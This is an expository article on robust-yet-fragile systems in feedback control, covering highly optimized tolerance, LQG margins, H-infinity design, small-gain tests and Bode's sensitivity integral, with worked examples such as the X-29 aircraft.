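# Robust-yet-fragile systems: H-infinity control, highly optimized tolerance, and what lies outside the uncertainty set

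## What it means to be robust and fragile at once

A robust-yet-fragile system withstands a wide range of disturbances, usually those it was designed or evolved to handle, but is badly harmed by others that may be quite small. Computer networks, a standard example, keep working when a router or cable fails, but a software bug can disable them.

Robust control and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) both deal with this pattern. Robust control is the branch of engineering concerned with machines whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. Its best-known form, H-infinity control, judges a design by the largest amplification it gives to any disturbance. HOT is a theory of why systems optimized against expected hazards suffer rare, very large failures. Jean Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology,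 introduced it in a short letter in 1998. Doyle had earlier helped to build robust control.

Carlson and Doyle's 1998 letter, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, lists robustness to "designed-for uncertainties" alongside "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations", but doesn't use the phrase "robust, yet fragile". That phrase appears, in quotation marks, in the abstract of their paper *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000). *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of robustness and fragility as one of the most important features of complex systems, and not an accident of evolution or engineering.

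### The vocabulary, from a thermostat

A household furnace with a thermostat has nearly all the parts the theory requires, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* begins with one. The plant is the thing being controlled, here the house and its furnace. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into actions on it. The thermostat compares the room temperature with the chosen temperature, opens the gas valve when the room is a little too cold and shuts it when the room is a little too warm. Each action changes the next measurement, and engineers call this loop feedback. A furnace on a timer that burns for twenty minutes every hour, whatever the weather, has no feedback, and engineers call this open-loop control.

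The same chapter puts numbers on the benefit, using a car's cruise control. In its simplified model, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1 percent uphill grade takes away 5. A controller that ignores the speedometer and sets the throttle at one tenth of the desired speed holds 65 mph perfectly on a level road and loses 5 mph on the hill. A feedback controller sets the throttle at ten times the gap between desired and measured speed, which gives

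speed = (100/101) × desired speed − (5/101) × grade

so that the same hill costs about 0.05 mph. (There is a small price: the car now runs about 0.6 mph slow on the level, which the designer can correct by raising the target.) Feedback also protects against mistakes about the car itself. Suppose the engine is weaker than the designer thought and a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph. Without feedback the car does 58.5 mph on a level road. With feedback its speed drops by less than a tenth of 1 mph.

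Feedback can be turned up only so far, because real plants take time to respond. Beyond some point, stronger corrections make the response worse or make the system unstable, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, call feedback a "powerful and dangerous strategy" for this sort of reason.

The figures of 10 and 5 mph make up a nominal model, the designer's single best description of the plant. For the house, the nominal model might give the heat lost through the walls for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. No such description is exact. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, therefore write the plant as

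y = (P + Δ)u + n

where u is the input (the gas burned), y the output (the room temperature), P the nominal model, Δ the unknown error in that model, and n an unknown disturbance from outside, such as wind or an open door. Both Δ and n are perturbations, a word that covers any departure from the nominal model, including a flaw in the design. The designer does not know their values but assumes that they lie within stated limits. The uncertainty set is the collection of perturbations, or of possible plants, that a design must withstand.

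An installer might assume, for instance, that the temperature outside never falls below −10°F and that the walls leak at most a fifth more heat than the drawings imply. The textbook chapter says the furnace must produce more heat than the house loses "on the worst day", which for the installer means the worst day in the uncertainty set. If the calculations are right, they support a guarantee, which is a proved bound on performance together with the conditions under which it holds. A night at −25°F falls outside those conditions, so the guarantee does not apply, but it is not false.

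Engineers first write down the uncertainty set, then check that the loop stays stable for every plant in it, and finally check that performance is good enough for every plant in it. Schuster (2023) teaches this order in *Multivariable Robust Control* and describes the first step as a way to "clarify what we know about what we don't know". None of the steps establishes that the real plant belongs to the set. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explicitly assume that it does. Good modelling reduces how much the engineer must take on faith, but Doyle and colleagues say that a "leap of faith" will always remain.

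### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, give the definition of robustness on which the rest of this discussion depends. A claim of robustness must specify a system, a property of that system, and a set of perturbations under which the property stays the same. A formal treatment also needs a measure of sameness, since a room that drifts by half a degree has not strictly kept its temperature. The claim that an aircraft is robust can't be checked until the property and the perturbations are specified. Alderson and Doyle allow calling a whole system robust only as a loose way of saying that its tradeoffs are well handled.

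Some definitions of robustness are less strict. The chapter *Robustness in biological and social systems* (2012) defines it as the invariance of structure or function after "a nontrivial perturbation" to important components, without specifying which perturbation. This definition may be enough to describe a general trait of living things, but it helps little in comparing two designs, because almost any design can look good under conveniently chosen perturbations.

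A claim of fragility must specify the same three parts. Fragility means a large loss of performance from a small perturbation of a particular kind, which Csete and Doyle describe as "possibly small but specific" variations. When both terms are fully specified, "robust yet fragile" is not a contradiction, because a system can keep a property under one set of perturbations and lose it under another, or lose a different property.

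During a renovation at the home of one of the textbook's authors, builders put the new ovens against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and his study gets cold. The house is robust and fragile at the same time, because the temperature at the thermostat is robust to changes in the weather while the temperature in the study is fragile to a hot oven near the thermostat.

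The interesting claim about robust-yet-fragile systems is causal: the means by which a system becomes robust to one set of perturbations also make it fragile to another. Merely having both properties is unremarkable, since even a brick withstands rain and breaks under a hammer. In the oven example, the control loop that protects the house from the weather also causes the harm. A furnace on a timer would have kept heating the study through dinner, though it would have done a poor job on most other days.

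Alderson and Doyle argue that automatic control is the primary source of the robust-yet-fragile pattern in complex systems, because the mechanisms that make a system robust in normal operation can make it extremely fragile if they fail or someone hijacks them. Their examples, which range from diabetes and cancer to the Internet, make this mechanism plausible. But they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are poor evidence of how often or how strongly it operates.

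### Resilience, redundancy and caution

People often use three other words to mean robustness. Proverbio and Boccaletti (2026) report in *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* that network theorists, ecologists, physicists and engineers still lack a common terminology for robustness and resilience. The definitions below are therefore partly a matter of choice, but the properties they describe are different.

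Resilience here means recovery after damage. Suppose a storm cuts the power for a night and a house cools to 45°F. When the power returns in the morning, the thermostat restarts the furnace, and the rooms are warm again by noon. The indoor temperature was not robust to the power cut, because it fell by more than twenty degrees, but it was resilient, because it recovered. A system can have either quality without the other, so a designer who wants both has to check for each separately.

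Redundancy, the provision of spare parts that can take over from failed ones, makes a system robust to a particular set of perturbations, those in which a part fails but its spare does not. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket met a failure outside that set. As Alderson and Doyle recount, a software error crashed the primary flight computer shortly after launch. The system switched to the backup computer, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and was not needed in that phase of the flight. Because both computers ran the same program, the backup gave good protection against a broken circuit but could not protect against a mistake in the program.

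Caution means choosing actions that lose little if things go wrong. A family leaving for the winter can rely on the thermostat to keep the water pipes from freezing, or it can drain the pipes. Once they are drained, a heating failure can't burst them, even if it happens for a reason nobody thought to list, though the heating itself is no more reliable. The drawback is that the house has no running water until someone refills the system.

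Robust design often makes it safe to do something that would otherwise be reckless, rather than making a system more cautious. The Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that the textbook chapter mentions, falls over as soon as its control is switched off, but feedback makes it rideable. A common engineering compromise between the two, which Carlson and Doyle describe as backing off from the peak, is to accept somewhat less performance than the best design could deliver in return for more room for error.

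### Three sources of fragility

A robust-yet-fragile system typically works well for a long time and then has a failure out of proportion to its cause. This pattern can have at least three explanations, which call for different remedies.

Some fragility is unavoidable, whatever the design. Bode's integral formula, a theorem about feedback, is the clearest example. In the simple loop that Csete and Doyle analyse, every reduction in the effect of disturbances at some frequencies comes with an equal increase, suitably measured, at others. They call this "conservation of fragility". The designer can still choose where the increase falls, and Csete and Doyle advise putting it where it is tolerable and where uncertainty is relatively small. There may be other limits of this type. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers analytical and numerical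 evidence that networks with linear dynamics cannot be maximally robust and maximally effective at once. Mathematical results like these are conclusive only for systems that meet their conditions.

A different explanation is that the criterion for a good design left something out. The thermostat meets its design criterion, which is to hold the temperature at one spot on one wall, but that criterion does not include the temperature in the study. Control theory once had a similar gap. According to Doyle and colleagues, researchers did not find a tractable mathematical way to bring uncertainty about the plant back into their problems until the early 1980s, although the need for it seems obvious. If a method judges designs only by their performance on the nominal model, the designs it ranks best may tolerate very little error in that model. In principle, the designer can fix this kind of fragility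 by adding the missing item to the criterion, or a second sensor to the house, and then finding out what drawbacks the addition has.

Fragility can also arise when a designer moves resources away from hazards that seem unlikely. For example, a householder who can afford to insulate only one wall chooses the north wall because the cold wind nearly always comes from there. The householder's criterion includes an east wind, but gives it little weight because it is improbable. Similarly, in Carlson and Doyle's forest model, optimization concentrates firebreaks where sparks are likely and leaves large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle trace the occasional large losses to tradeoffs between yield, the cost of resources and tolerance to risk in a fuller 1999 paper, *Highly optimized tolerance*.

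If the probabilities are right, spreading the protection more evenly would reduce those rare losses but make the average worse. The same layout becomes a liability if the probabilities are wrong or change. More protection can help, but it reduces yield. The evidence for this mechanism comes first from a model that its inventors describe as "at best remotely connected with forest management", and whether the mechanism explains real systems has to be tested empirically.

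The three kinds of fragility differ in what would remove them. If a better criterion would remove the fragility, the original criterion left something out. If a larger budget or a more accurate list of probabilities would remove it, the fragility comes from how resources were allocated. If a theorem rules out removing it, the designer can only choose where to put it. Real failures can combine these kinds.

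The same issue arises for an AI agent that hedges by considering a set of candidate probability models, which decision theorists call an ambiguity set, and choosing the action whose worst result across them is best. Such an agent might be cautious everywhere, or it might be vulnerable, without knowing it, in worlds outside that set.

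## H-infinity control: designing for the worst case in a stated set

Control engineers took up worst-case design after learning how fragile a controller can be when it is optimised for average performance on a single model. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which theorists favoured in the 1960s and 1970s, produces controllers of this kind.

### LQG and its missing margins

LQG, short for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, assumes that the plant obeys linear equations, that the designer scores a controller by a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, and that the disturbances are Gaussian noise of known strength. A computer can then find the one controller with the lowest average score. Its estimator combines the measurements with the nominal model to guess the plant's full internal state, and its regulator multiplies that guess by fixed gains. Bernhardsson and Åström, in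 *Control System Design*, attribute LQG's popularity to its automated procedure, its ability to handle plants with many inputs and outputs, and the absolute scale of merit it gave engineers. They add that engineers used it for the space programme and for aircraft, where good models were often available.

The score does not penalise errors in the model. This seemed harmless at first, because the regulator has generous stability margins when it can measure the whole state and needs no estimator. (A stability margin is how far a loop can change in a stated way before it becomes unstable.) The regulator's loop stays stable if its gain falls to half the intended value or rises without limit. But most real plants need an estimator, and nobody knew what margins the complete LQG controller could guarantee. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it guarantees none.

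His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one noisy sensor. Two numbers fix the design: q, the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the noise that drives the plant. Suppose the actuator is really m times as strong as the nominal model implies, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

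When q and σ both equal 1, an actuator 6 percent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. When both equal 1,000, an actuator 0.1 percent stronger than expected is enough, and larger values shrink the margin toward zero. Designers had often raised these two numbers because they believed this made their controllers less sensitive.

The plant is not to blame. Its measured output y obeys y″ − 2y′ + y = mu, where u is the controller's command and each prime marks a rate of change. If the controller applies u = −(3y + 6y′), the loop obeys

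y″ + (6m − 2)y′ + (1 + 3m)y = 0

and is stable for every m above one third. This controller would score terribly under LQG, because taking the rate of change of a noisy measurement magnifies the noise, but it can live with a large error in the actuator's strength. The fragility in the counterexample therefore comes from a criterion that left something out. Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, a set of workshop slides, separates the two issues in the same way: no method can guarantee margins for every plant, since some plants are too hard to control, but LQG "can be gratuitously fragile" as well. He also grants that it "isn't completely useless" and that adjustments help. The practical advice in the 1978 note was modest: LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as their more traditional colleagues already did.

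### Measuring a loop by its largest amplification

George Zames, an engineer at McGill University, questioned the assumption that the designer knows the statistics of the disturbance. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) pointed out that the usual optimal methods minimise the response to a single known spectrum or random process. But an audio engineer often faces one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and knows the set of possible signals but not which one will occur. Zames proposed treating both disturbances and plants as members of sets, and judging a controller by its gain, the largest amplification it allows.

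Engineers describe a linear system by its transfer function, G. If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, with a different height and a shift in time. The complex number G(jω), where j is the square root of −1, gives both changes at frequency ω. Its magnitude is the ratio of the output height to the input height, and its angle, or phase, gives the shift. Engineers usually write G as a function of s, which stands for the operation "rate of change", and substitute s = jω for a particular frequency.

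A very simple unstable plant shows most of what the theory can do. Let the deviation y from a target obey

dy/dt = y + u

so that the plant's transfer function is P = 1/(s − 1). Left alone, a deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second, somewhat as a stick balanced on a palm tips further the more it leans. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, u = −ky, and its only adjustable number is the gain k. The loop then obeys dy/dt = (1 − k)y, which is stable when k is above 1.

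Write L for the product of plant and controller, here k/(s − 1). Two further transfer functions describe the closed loop:

S = 1/(1 + L) = (s − 1)/(s + k − 1)

T = 1 − S = L/(1 + L) = k/(s + k − 1)

The sensitivity function, S, is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance at the output. With k = 5, for example, a steady disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size. The complementary sensitivity function, T, gives the output's response to commands and, apart from a change of sign, to sensor noise. S and T add up to 1 at every frequency, so a designer can't make both small at the same frequency. In their textbook, Doyle and colleagues describe this tradeoff as the main issue in design.

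The H-infinity norm of a stable transfer function G, written ‖G‖∞, is the peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies. As Scherer explains in *Theory of Robust Control*, it is also the largest possible ratio of output size to input size over all signals of finite energy, where a signal's size is the square root of its total energy. The LQG criterion averages over frequencies, so a tall, narrow peak in the response may add very little to it, whereas the H-infinity criterion depends only on the peak's height.

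Zames recognised that the criterion is useless when applied to S alone. Physical plants hardly respond at very high frequencies, so L goes to zero and S goes to 1 there, whatever the controller. The norm of S can therefore never be below 1, and if the plant is already stable, disconnecting the controller achieves this minimum. Zames therefore multiplied S by a weight, W1, that is large at the frequencies where disturbances matter and small elsewhere. The requirement ‖W1S‖∞ < 1 then means |S| must stay below 1/|W1| at each frequency.

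### The small-gain test

Errors in the plant need a set of their own. Suppose the true plant is (1 + Δ)P, where P is the nominal model and Δ is a relative error, which engineers call a multiplicative perturbation. Suppose also that Δ is stable and that its magnitude is at most d at every frequency. With d = 0.2, the real response may differ from the predicted one by up to 20 percent, in height, in phase or in some mixture of the two. If the nominal loop is stable, the loop stays stable for every such perturbation provided that

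d × ‖T‖∞ < 1.

The reason lies in one line of algebra:

1 + (1 + Δ)L = (1 + L)(1 + ΔT)

As a perturbation grows from zero, the loop can lose stability only when the left side reaches zero at some frequency. The factor 1 + L is not zero because the nominal loop is stable, and 1 + ΔT can't be zero because ΔT has a magnitude below 1. A signal that passes through the unknown part of the plant returns multiplied by ΔT, so it dies away if every trip around the loop shrinks it. Engineers call this the small-gain argument.

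Conversely, if d × ‖T‖∞ is 1 or more, some perturbation in the set makes the loop unstable, so the test is exact for this uncertainty set.

In the example, |T| is largest at zero frequency, where it equals k/(k − 1). The loop therefore tolerates any perturbation smaller than (k − 1)/k, which is 50 percent for k = 2, 80 percent for k = 5 and 95 percent for k = 20. If the plant loses 80 percent of its response when k = 5, it is at that limit, and the feedback acts as though k were 1, which only just balances the plant's own growth.

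More gain is always better by this measure, but no controller can exceed 100 percent. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use the fact that T must equal 1 at an unstable pole of the plant, a value of s at which P becomes infinite. Here that value is s = 1, so ‖T‖∞ can't be less than 1. A gain of 20 thus comes within five percentage points of the best possible result.

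### A delay outside the set

If the sensor reports late by a time τ, the delay multiplies the plant by e^(−τs). This is a perturbation Δ = e^(−τs) − 1, with magnitude 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which reaches 2, or a 200 percent error, at the frequency ω = π/τ. Shortening the delay moves this peak to a higher frequency without lowering it, so even a microsecond delay lies outside every flat uncertainty set that a controller for this plant could tolerate. The loop may well survive a short delay, but the flat test can't establish that.

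A direct calculation can. At the edge of instability the loop oscillates steadily at some frequency w, which requires

k e^(−jwτ) = 1 − jw.

The magnitudes of the two sides agree when w = √(k² − 1), and their angles agree when wτ = arctan(w). The longest tolerable delay is therefore arctan(w)/w. The next paragraphs explain the test for delays used in the last column of the table.

| Gain k | Flat perturbation tolerated | Delay tolerated | Delay test (must be below 1) |
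|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 s | 0.38 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.28 s | 0.75 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.076 s | 1.45 |

The controller that best tolerates flat perturbations is the worst at tolerating delays. Raising the gain indefinitely would bring the tolerance to flat perturbations arbitrarily close to 100 percent and the tolerance to delays arbitrarily close to zero. This is the robust-yet-fragile pattern in the causal sense, since the same change to the controller produces both effects. An engineer who computed only the tolerance to flat perturbations would see it improve and miss the loss of tolerance to delays.

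The engineer could have put delays on the list, by means of a frequency weight. Instead of a constant d, the designer chooses a function W2 whose magnitude at each frequency is the largest relative error expected there, and the test becomes ‖W2T‖∞ < 1. Doyle and colleagues supply a weight that covers every delay up to a tenth of a second:

W2 = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1)

This weight allows almost no error at low frequencies and about 210 percent at high ones. With it, the peak of |W2T| for the example is 0.21k/(0.9 + 0.1k), which gives the values in the table's last column. Gains of 2 and 5 pass. A gain of 20 fails, as it should, since it tolerates a delay of only 0.076 seconds.

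The weighted test rejects some gains that would keep the system stable. It passes gains only up to about 8, although the direct calculation shows that gains up to about 15 would keep the system stable with a delay of a tenth of a second. The test is stricter because the weight describes a disk of possible errors at each frequency, and the disk contains many perturbations that are not delays. Doyle and colleagues call this conservativeness, and accept it because disks make the mathematics simple.

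The delay weight is zero at zero frequency, so its set also excludes any plant whose steady response is even slightly weaker than the model's. A designer who wants to cover both the delay and a 50 percent flat error can add the two weights. With the combined weight, a gain of 2 fails because it is already exactly at its limit for flat errors. A gain of 3 passes, and a gain of 5 fails.

### Where the weights come from

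The designer uses weights to specify what he or she anticipates. W1 describes the disturbances and commands that matter, and W2 describes how the plant may differ from its model. One method in the textbook is to measure the plant's frequency response several times, fit a nominal model to the results, and make W2 large enough to cover every departure seen. If the engineers never tested the plant with a cold sensor or a worn valve, they have no measurements that would justify making W2 larger to cover those conditions.

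The designer must choose the weights before the H-infinity optimization can begin. In a Boeing design study presented in 1989, Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel call converting their specifications into an H-infinity problem "the most interesting and difficult step". A controller can be optimal for weights that describe the aircraft poorly.

Designers often know more about errors than their sizes. For example, they may know that one error comes from an uncertain mass and another from an actuator, and that the two vary independently. This description is called structured uncertainty, and a single disk cannot represent it. In the example with the combined weight, a gain of 5 would keep the loop stable under any constant gain error of up to 50 percent together with a delay of a tenth of a second. It fails the test only because the disk also contains perturbations of other forms. The structured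 singular value, written μ, avoids much of this problem by considering only perturbations of the stated form. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest such perturbation that makes the loop unstable. Designers can also treat a performance requirement as a fictitious perturbation, which lets them test stability and performance together. In μ-synthesis they alternate between designing an H-infinity controller for fixed scaling factors and adjusting the factors for that controller. A narrower set usually permits better performance, but the guarantee no longer covers the perturbations that the designer removes. In his 2014 slides, Doyle recalls that μ and H-infinity methods once seemed a panacea, and says that they are not.

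### A game against the disturbance

The small-gain test checks an existing controller. Finding a good one was laborious until the late 1980s, because the procedure used before then involved several matrix equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two Riccati equations, a type of matrix equation that LQG designers already used. The resulting controller has no more state variables than the plant and its weights together.

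They collect everything that enters from outside in a signal w and everything the designer wants to keep small, including control effort, in a signal z. The designer picks a number γ and asks for a controller that keeps the gain from w to z below γ. This amounts to a game over the quantity

(energy of z) − γ² × (energy of w).

The controller acts to make this quantity small, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make it large. Each unit of disturbance energy subtracts γ² from the quantity, which penalizes the opponent. When γ is very large, the opponent uses almost no disturbance, and the standard solution approaches the LQG controller. Lowering γ reduces the penalty and lets the opponent do more harm.

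The simple plant shows the game at work. Add a disturbance, so that dy/dt = y + u + w, let the controller measure y exactly, and let z consist of y and u with equal weight. The Riccati equation shrinks to a quadratic equation in one unknown, X:

(1 − 1/γ²)X² − 2X − 1 = 0

The controller is u = −Xy, where X is the positive solution, so the gain k is X. The opponent's best disturbance is w = (X/γ²)y. Unlike random noise, it always pushes the system away from the target in proportion to the deviation, which has the same effect as making the plant more unstable than the nominal one.

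With γ infinite, the gain is 2.4. It rises to 3.1 at γ = 2 and to 12 at γ = 1.1. By the delay formula, the tolerable delay falls from 0.52 seconds to 0.42 and then to 0.12. The stricter guarantee against disturbances therefore makes the system less tolerant of sensor delay, which the design problem did not include.

In this example, the required gain grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and no stabilising controller achieves a γ of 1 or less. An engineer who does not check for this limit can miss it, because the quadratic equation still has solutions for γ between about 0.71 and 1. Those solutions are negative, so the controller pushes the plant further from its target, and the loop is unstable even though the calculated frequency response stays below γ. For γ below about 0.71, the equation has no real solution.

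The formulas in the 1989 paper therefore apply only if the two Riccati equations have solutions of the right kind, neither solution is negative (in the sense that applies to matrices), and the two together are not too large compared with γ². Doyle, Glover and their colleagues expect this last condition to fail first in most problems. Computer programs can search for the smallest feasible γ by lowering it until a condition fails. A failure proves that no linear controller meets the specification with these weights. The engineer must then accept a larger γ, shorten the list of perturbations or change the plant.

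### Two guarantees with different limits

An H-infinity design can carry two guarantees, one about disturbances and one about plants, and they stop in different places.

If the loop is linear and its gain is below γ, the bound holds for disturbances of any size and shape with finite energy. A disturbance a thousand times larger produces an error at most a thousand times larger, and the designer needs no probabilities. But real actuators can only push so hard, which breaks the linearity the bound depends on. Suppose the actuator in the example can supply a push of at most 1 unit. Once y exceeds 1, the plant's own growth exceeds the strongest push available, and the deviation keeps growing whatever the gain k.

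The guarantee about plants ends at the edge of the uncertainty set, or at most a calculable distance beyond it. If the peak of |W2T| is 0.75, as it is for k = 5 with the delay weight, the loop would tolerate every perturbation in a set up to a third larger than the stated one. Outside that larger set, some plants would still be stable and others would not, and the engineer can't determine which from the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover small errors in the controller's own coefficients unless the designer includes them. Engineers later argued about how much such errors matter.

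Performance also degrades before stability is lost. A perturbation can multiply the effect of a disturbance by as much as 1/(1 − |W2T|). With k = 5 and a flat uncertainty set, losing 40 percent of the plant's response doubles the steady effect of an output disturbance, and losing 76 percent makes it twenty times as large. At 80 percent the loop is no longer stable. To guarantee performance, a design must therefore keep |W1S| + |W2T| below 1 at every frequency, which is a stricter test than the one for stability.

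Traditional gain and phase margins can mislead in a related way. Each correctly describes how much one quantity can change while the other stays fixed, but Doyle and colleagues warn that a loop with large margins for both can still become unstable when small changes in gain and phase occur together.

Within these limits, the designer can choose the weights, but no controller can satisfy every choice. Leong and Doyle prove that for a plant with an unstable pole at p and a delay of τ, ‖T‖∞ is at least e^(pτ) under any stabilising linear controller, a limit closely related to Bode's integral. For the simple plant, with p = 1, a delay of 0.6 seconds makes this minimum about 1.8, so no stabilising linear controller could guarantee stability against flat perturbations of more than about 55 percent.

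## Bode's integral: a limit that no controller escapes

Feedback that shrinks disturbances at some frequencies usually enlarges them at others. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published an exact account of this tradeoff in 1945, in work on feedback amplifiers. His theorem adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity function S over every frequency ω:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

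With an unstable pole at p, an uncorrected deviation grows in proportion to e^(pt). Bode proved the case with no unstable poles, where the right-hand side is zero. Freudenberg and Looze extended the result to unstable loops in the 1980s.

The theorem applies to a single loop that is stable once closed and whose plant and controller are linear and do not change over time. The loop gain L, the product of plant and controller, must also fall off fast enough at high frequencies. If L is a ratio of polynomials, it needs at least two more poles than zeros, so that its magnitude eventually falls at least as fast as 1/ω² (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, 2019).

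The logarithm of |S| is negative at frequencies where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. With no unstable poles, the negative and positive areas under the curve must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. A controller that halves disturbances over a band 1 rad/s wide might double them over another band of the same width, or enlarge them by 7 percent over a band ten times as wide. With an unstable pole at p, the positive area must exceed the negative area by πp.

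### Why the total stays fixed

The plant from the discussion of H-infinity control, dy/dt = y + u with u = −ky, does not meet the last premise. Its loop gain, k/(s − 1), has only one more pole than zeros. With k = 5, feedback shrinks disturbances at every frequency, and the integral is −1.5π instead of π. But this loop assumes an actuator that responds instantly. If the actuator has a lag of a tenth of a second, the loop gain becomes

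L = 10k / ((s − 1)(s + 10))

and the theorem applies.

| Gain k | Steady disturbance remaining | Peak of \|S\| | Frequency of the peak | Integral of ln\|S\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.22 | 3.2 rad/s | π |
| 5 | 25% | 1.36 | 7.6 rad/s | π |
| 20 | 5% | 1.94 | 14.9 rad/s | π |

A gain of 2 stabilises the plant but does not reduce disturbances at any frequency. Higher gains suppress slow disturbances much better but amplify fast ones more, while the integral stays the same.

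The proof for such loops is short. If L = N/D, where N and D are polynomials, then S = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the open-loop poles, and the roots of D + N are the closed-loop poles. The integral of ln|S| equals (π/2)(d_open − d_closed), where d_open and d_closed are the total distances of the open-loop and closed-loop poles from the imaginary axis. If D has at least two more roots than N, adding N leaves the first two coefficients of D unchanged. Those coefficients determine the sum of the roots, so feedback can move the poles without changing their sum.

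In the example, the open-loop poles are 1 and −10, so they sum to −9 and their total distance from the imaginary axis is 11. The closed-loop poles also sum to −9, but they are all stable, so their total distance is 9. The difference of 2, multiplied by π/2, gives π. Emami-Naeini and de Roover interpret the formula as comparing open-loop and closed-loop speeds, since poles further to the left give faster responses. When L has only one more pole than zeros, feedback can make the poles faster in total, which lowers the integral.

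### Spreading the cost

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, devoted the first Bode Prize Lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), to the theorem. He proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but can't get rid of it. He complained that modern design software did the digging by remote control, so its users often didn't look at where the dirt had gone.

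Some theorists replied that the theorem hardly restricts designers, who want to suppress disturbances only over a limited band and can spread the amplification over the infinite range of higher frequencies. In the earlier example, spreading the amplification over a band of 100 rad/s reduces it from 7 percent to 0.7 percent, and a wider band reduces it further.

Stein (2003), in the published version of the lecture, answers that a thin layer of amplification is very hard to build. For ln|S| to equal a small constant ε over a wide band, |1 + L| must stay at about 1 − ε throughout that band, so L has to follow a nearly circular path around −1 with great accuracy instead of fading away. Hardware is not that predictable at high frequencies, because structures bend, computers sample at finite rates and actuators run out of power. Stein defines the available bandwidth as the frequency up to which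 L stays close to its design. Beyond it, the designer can count on the loop gain falling quickly, but not on its exact value. Nearly all the suppression and amplification must therefore fit below this frequency. When the available bandwidth is small, suppression at some frequencies requires strong amplification at others.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover agree that spreading the amplification over a wide range of frequencies is rarely practical. They add that this cannot work even in theory if the plant has a zero in the right half-plane. Such a plant often responds in the wrong direction at first. A related integral for these plants gives less and less weight to higher frequencies, so slight amplification spread across them cannot make up for suppression at lower frequencies.

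Stable systems can have the same problem. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, describes the tuning of SORCE, a NASA satellite launched in 2003 to measure solar radiation. Its engineers first followed the usual practice and maximised the controller's bandwidth while keeping reasonable stability margins. The satellite only narrowly met its pointing requirement, because noise from its star trackers was at frequencies where |S| was above 1. Halving the bandwidth greatly improved pointing in a high-fidelity simulation and raised the phase margin from 45 to 60 degrees. The satellite then flew for years with a reduced bandwidth and met its science requirements.

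In their simpler example, a controller for a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft, the peak of |S| grows quickly as bandwidth increases. It is 1.34 at half the standard bandwidth, 1.92 at the standard bandwidth, and 3.29 at one and a half times the standard. The best design depends on the disturbances. If nearly all of them are slow, suppressing them may be worth a tall peak at higher frequencies.

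### Estimating the peak for the X-29

The X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the wings, which adds weight and works against the lift. Its designers deliberately made the X-29 unstable because a less stable design reduces both penalties. In an unstable aircraft, lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, so when the nose rises, the extra lift pushes it higher. The designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the point where the lift acts moves forward at subsonic speeds, and the unstable pole there reached 6 rad/s. At that rate an error in pitch doubles about every 0.12 seconds, far too fast for a pilot to control unaided for long.

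Stein estimated the smallest possible peak of |S| from three numbers: the unstable pole p, the frequency W1 up to which the designers wanted good performance, and the available bandwidth Wa. He assumed that |S| rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a level M at W1, stays at M up to Wa, and equals 1 beyond that. The flat stretch keeps the peak as low as possible, because any dip below M would require a rise somewhere else. Integrating ln|S| over the three ranges gives

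W1(ln M − 1) + (Wa − W1) ln M + 0 = πp

and therefore

M = exp[(πp + W1)/Wa].

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, W1 = 3 and Wa = 40 rad/s, which give M ≈ 1.73. Since 1/|S| is the distance from L to −1, the value at which the loop becomes unstable, this peak guarantees a phase margin of 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), or about 34 degrees, less than the 45 required by the military specification. The same peak guarantees a gain margin of about 2.4, above the required factor of 2. To guarantee 45 degrees, M would have to be at most 1.31. By the formula, that would require an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s or an unstable pole no faster than 2.45 rad/s.

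Several design teams had worked on the controller with the most advanced software of the time. According to Stein, they argued for years over what one team or another was doing wrong, and only late on agreed that the limit was real. The X-29 flew because it received an exemption from the specification. Stein built a realisable loop with nearly the ideal shape. It had a phase margin of 35 degrees and closely resembled the loop that engineers later measured in flight.

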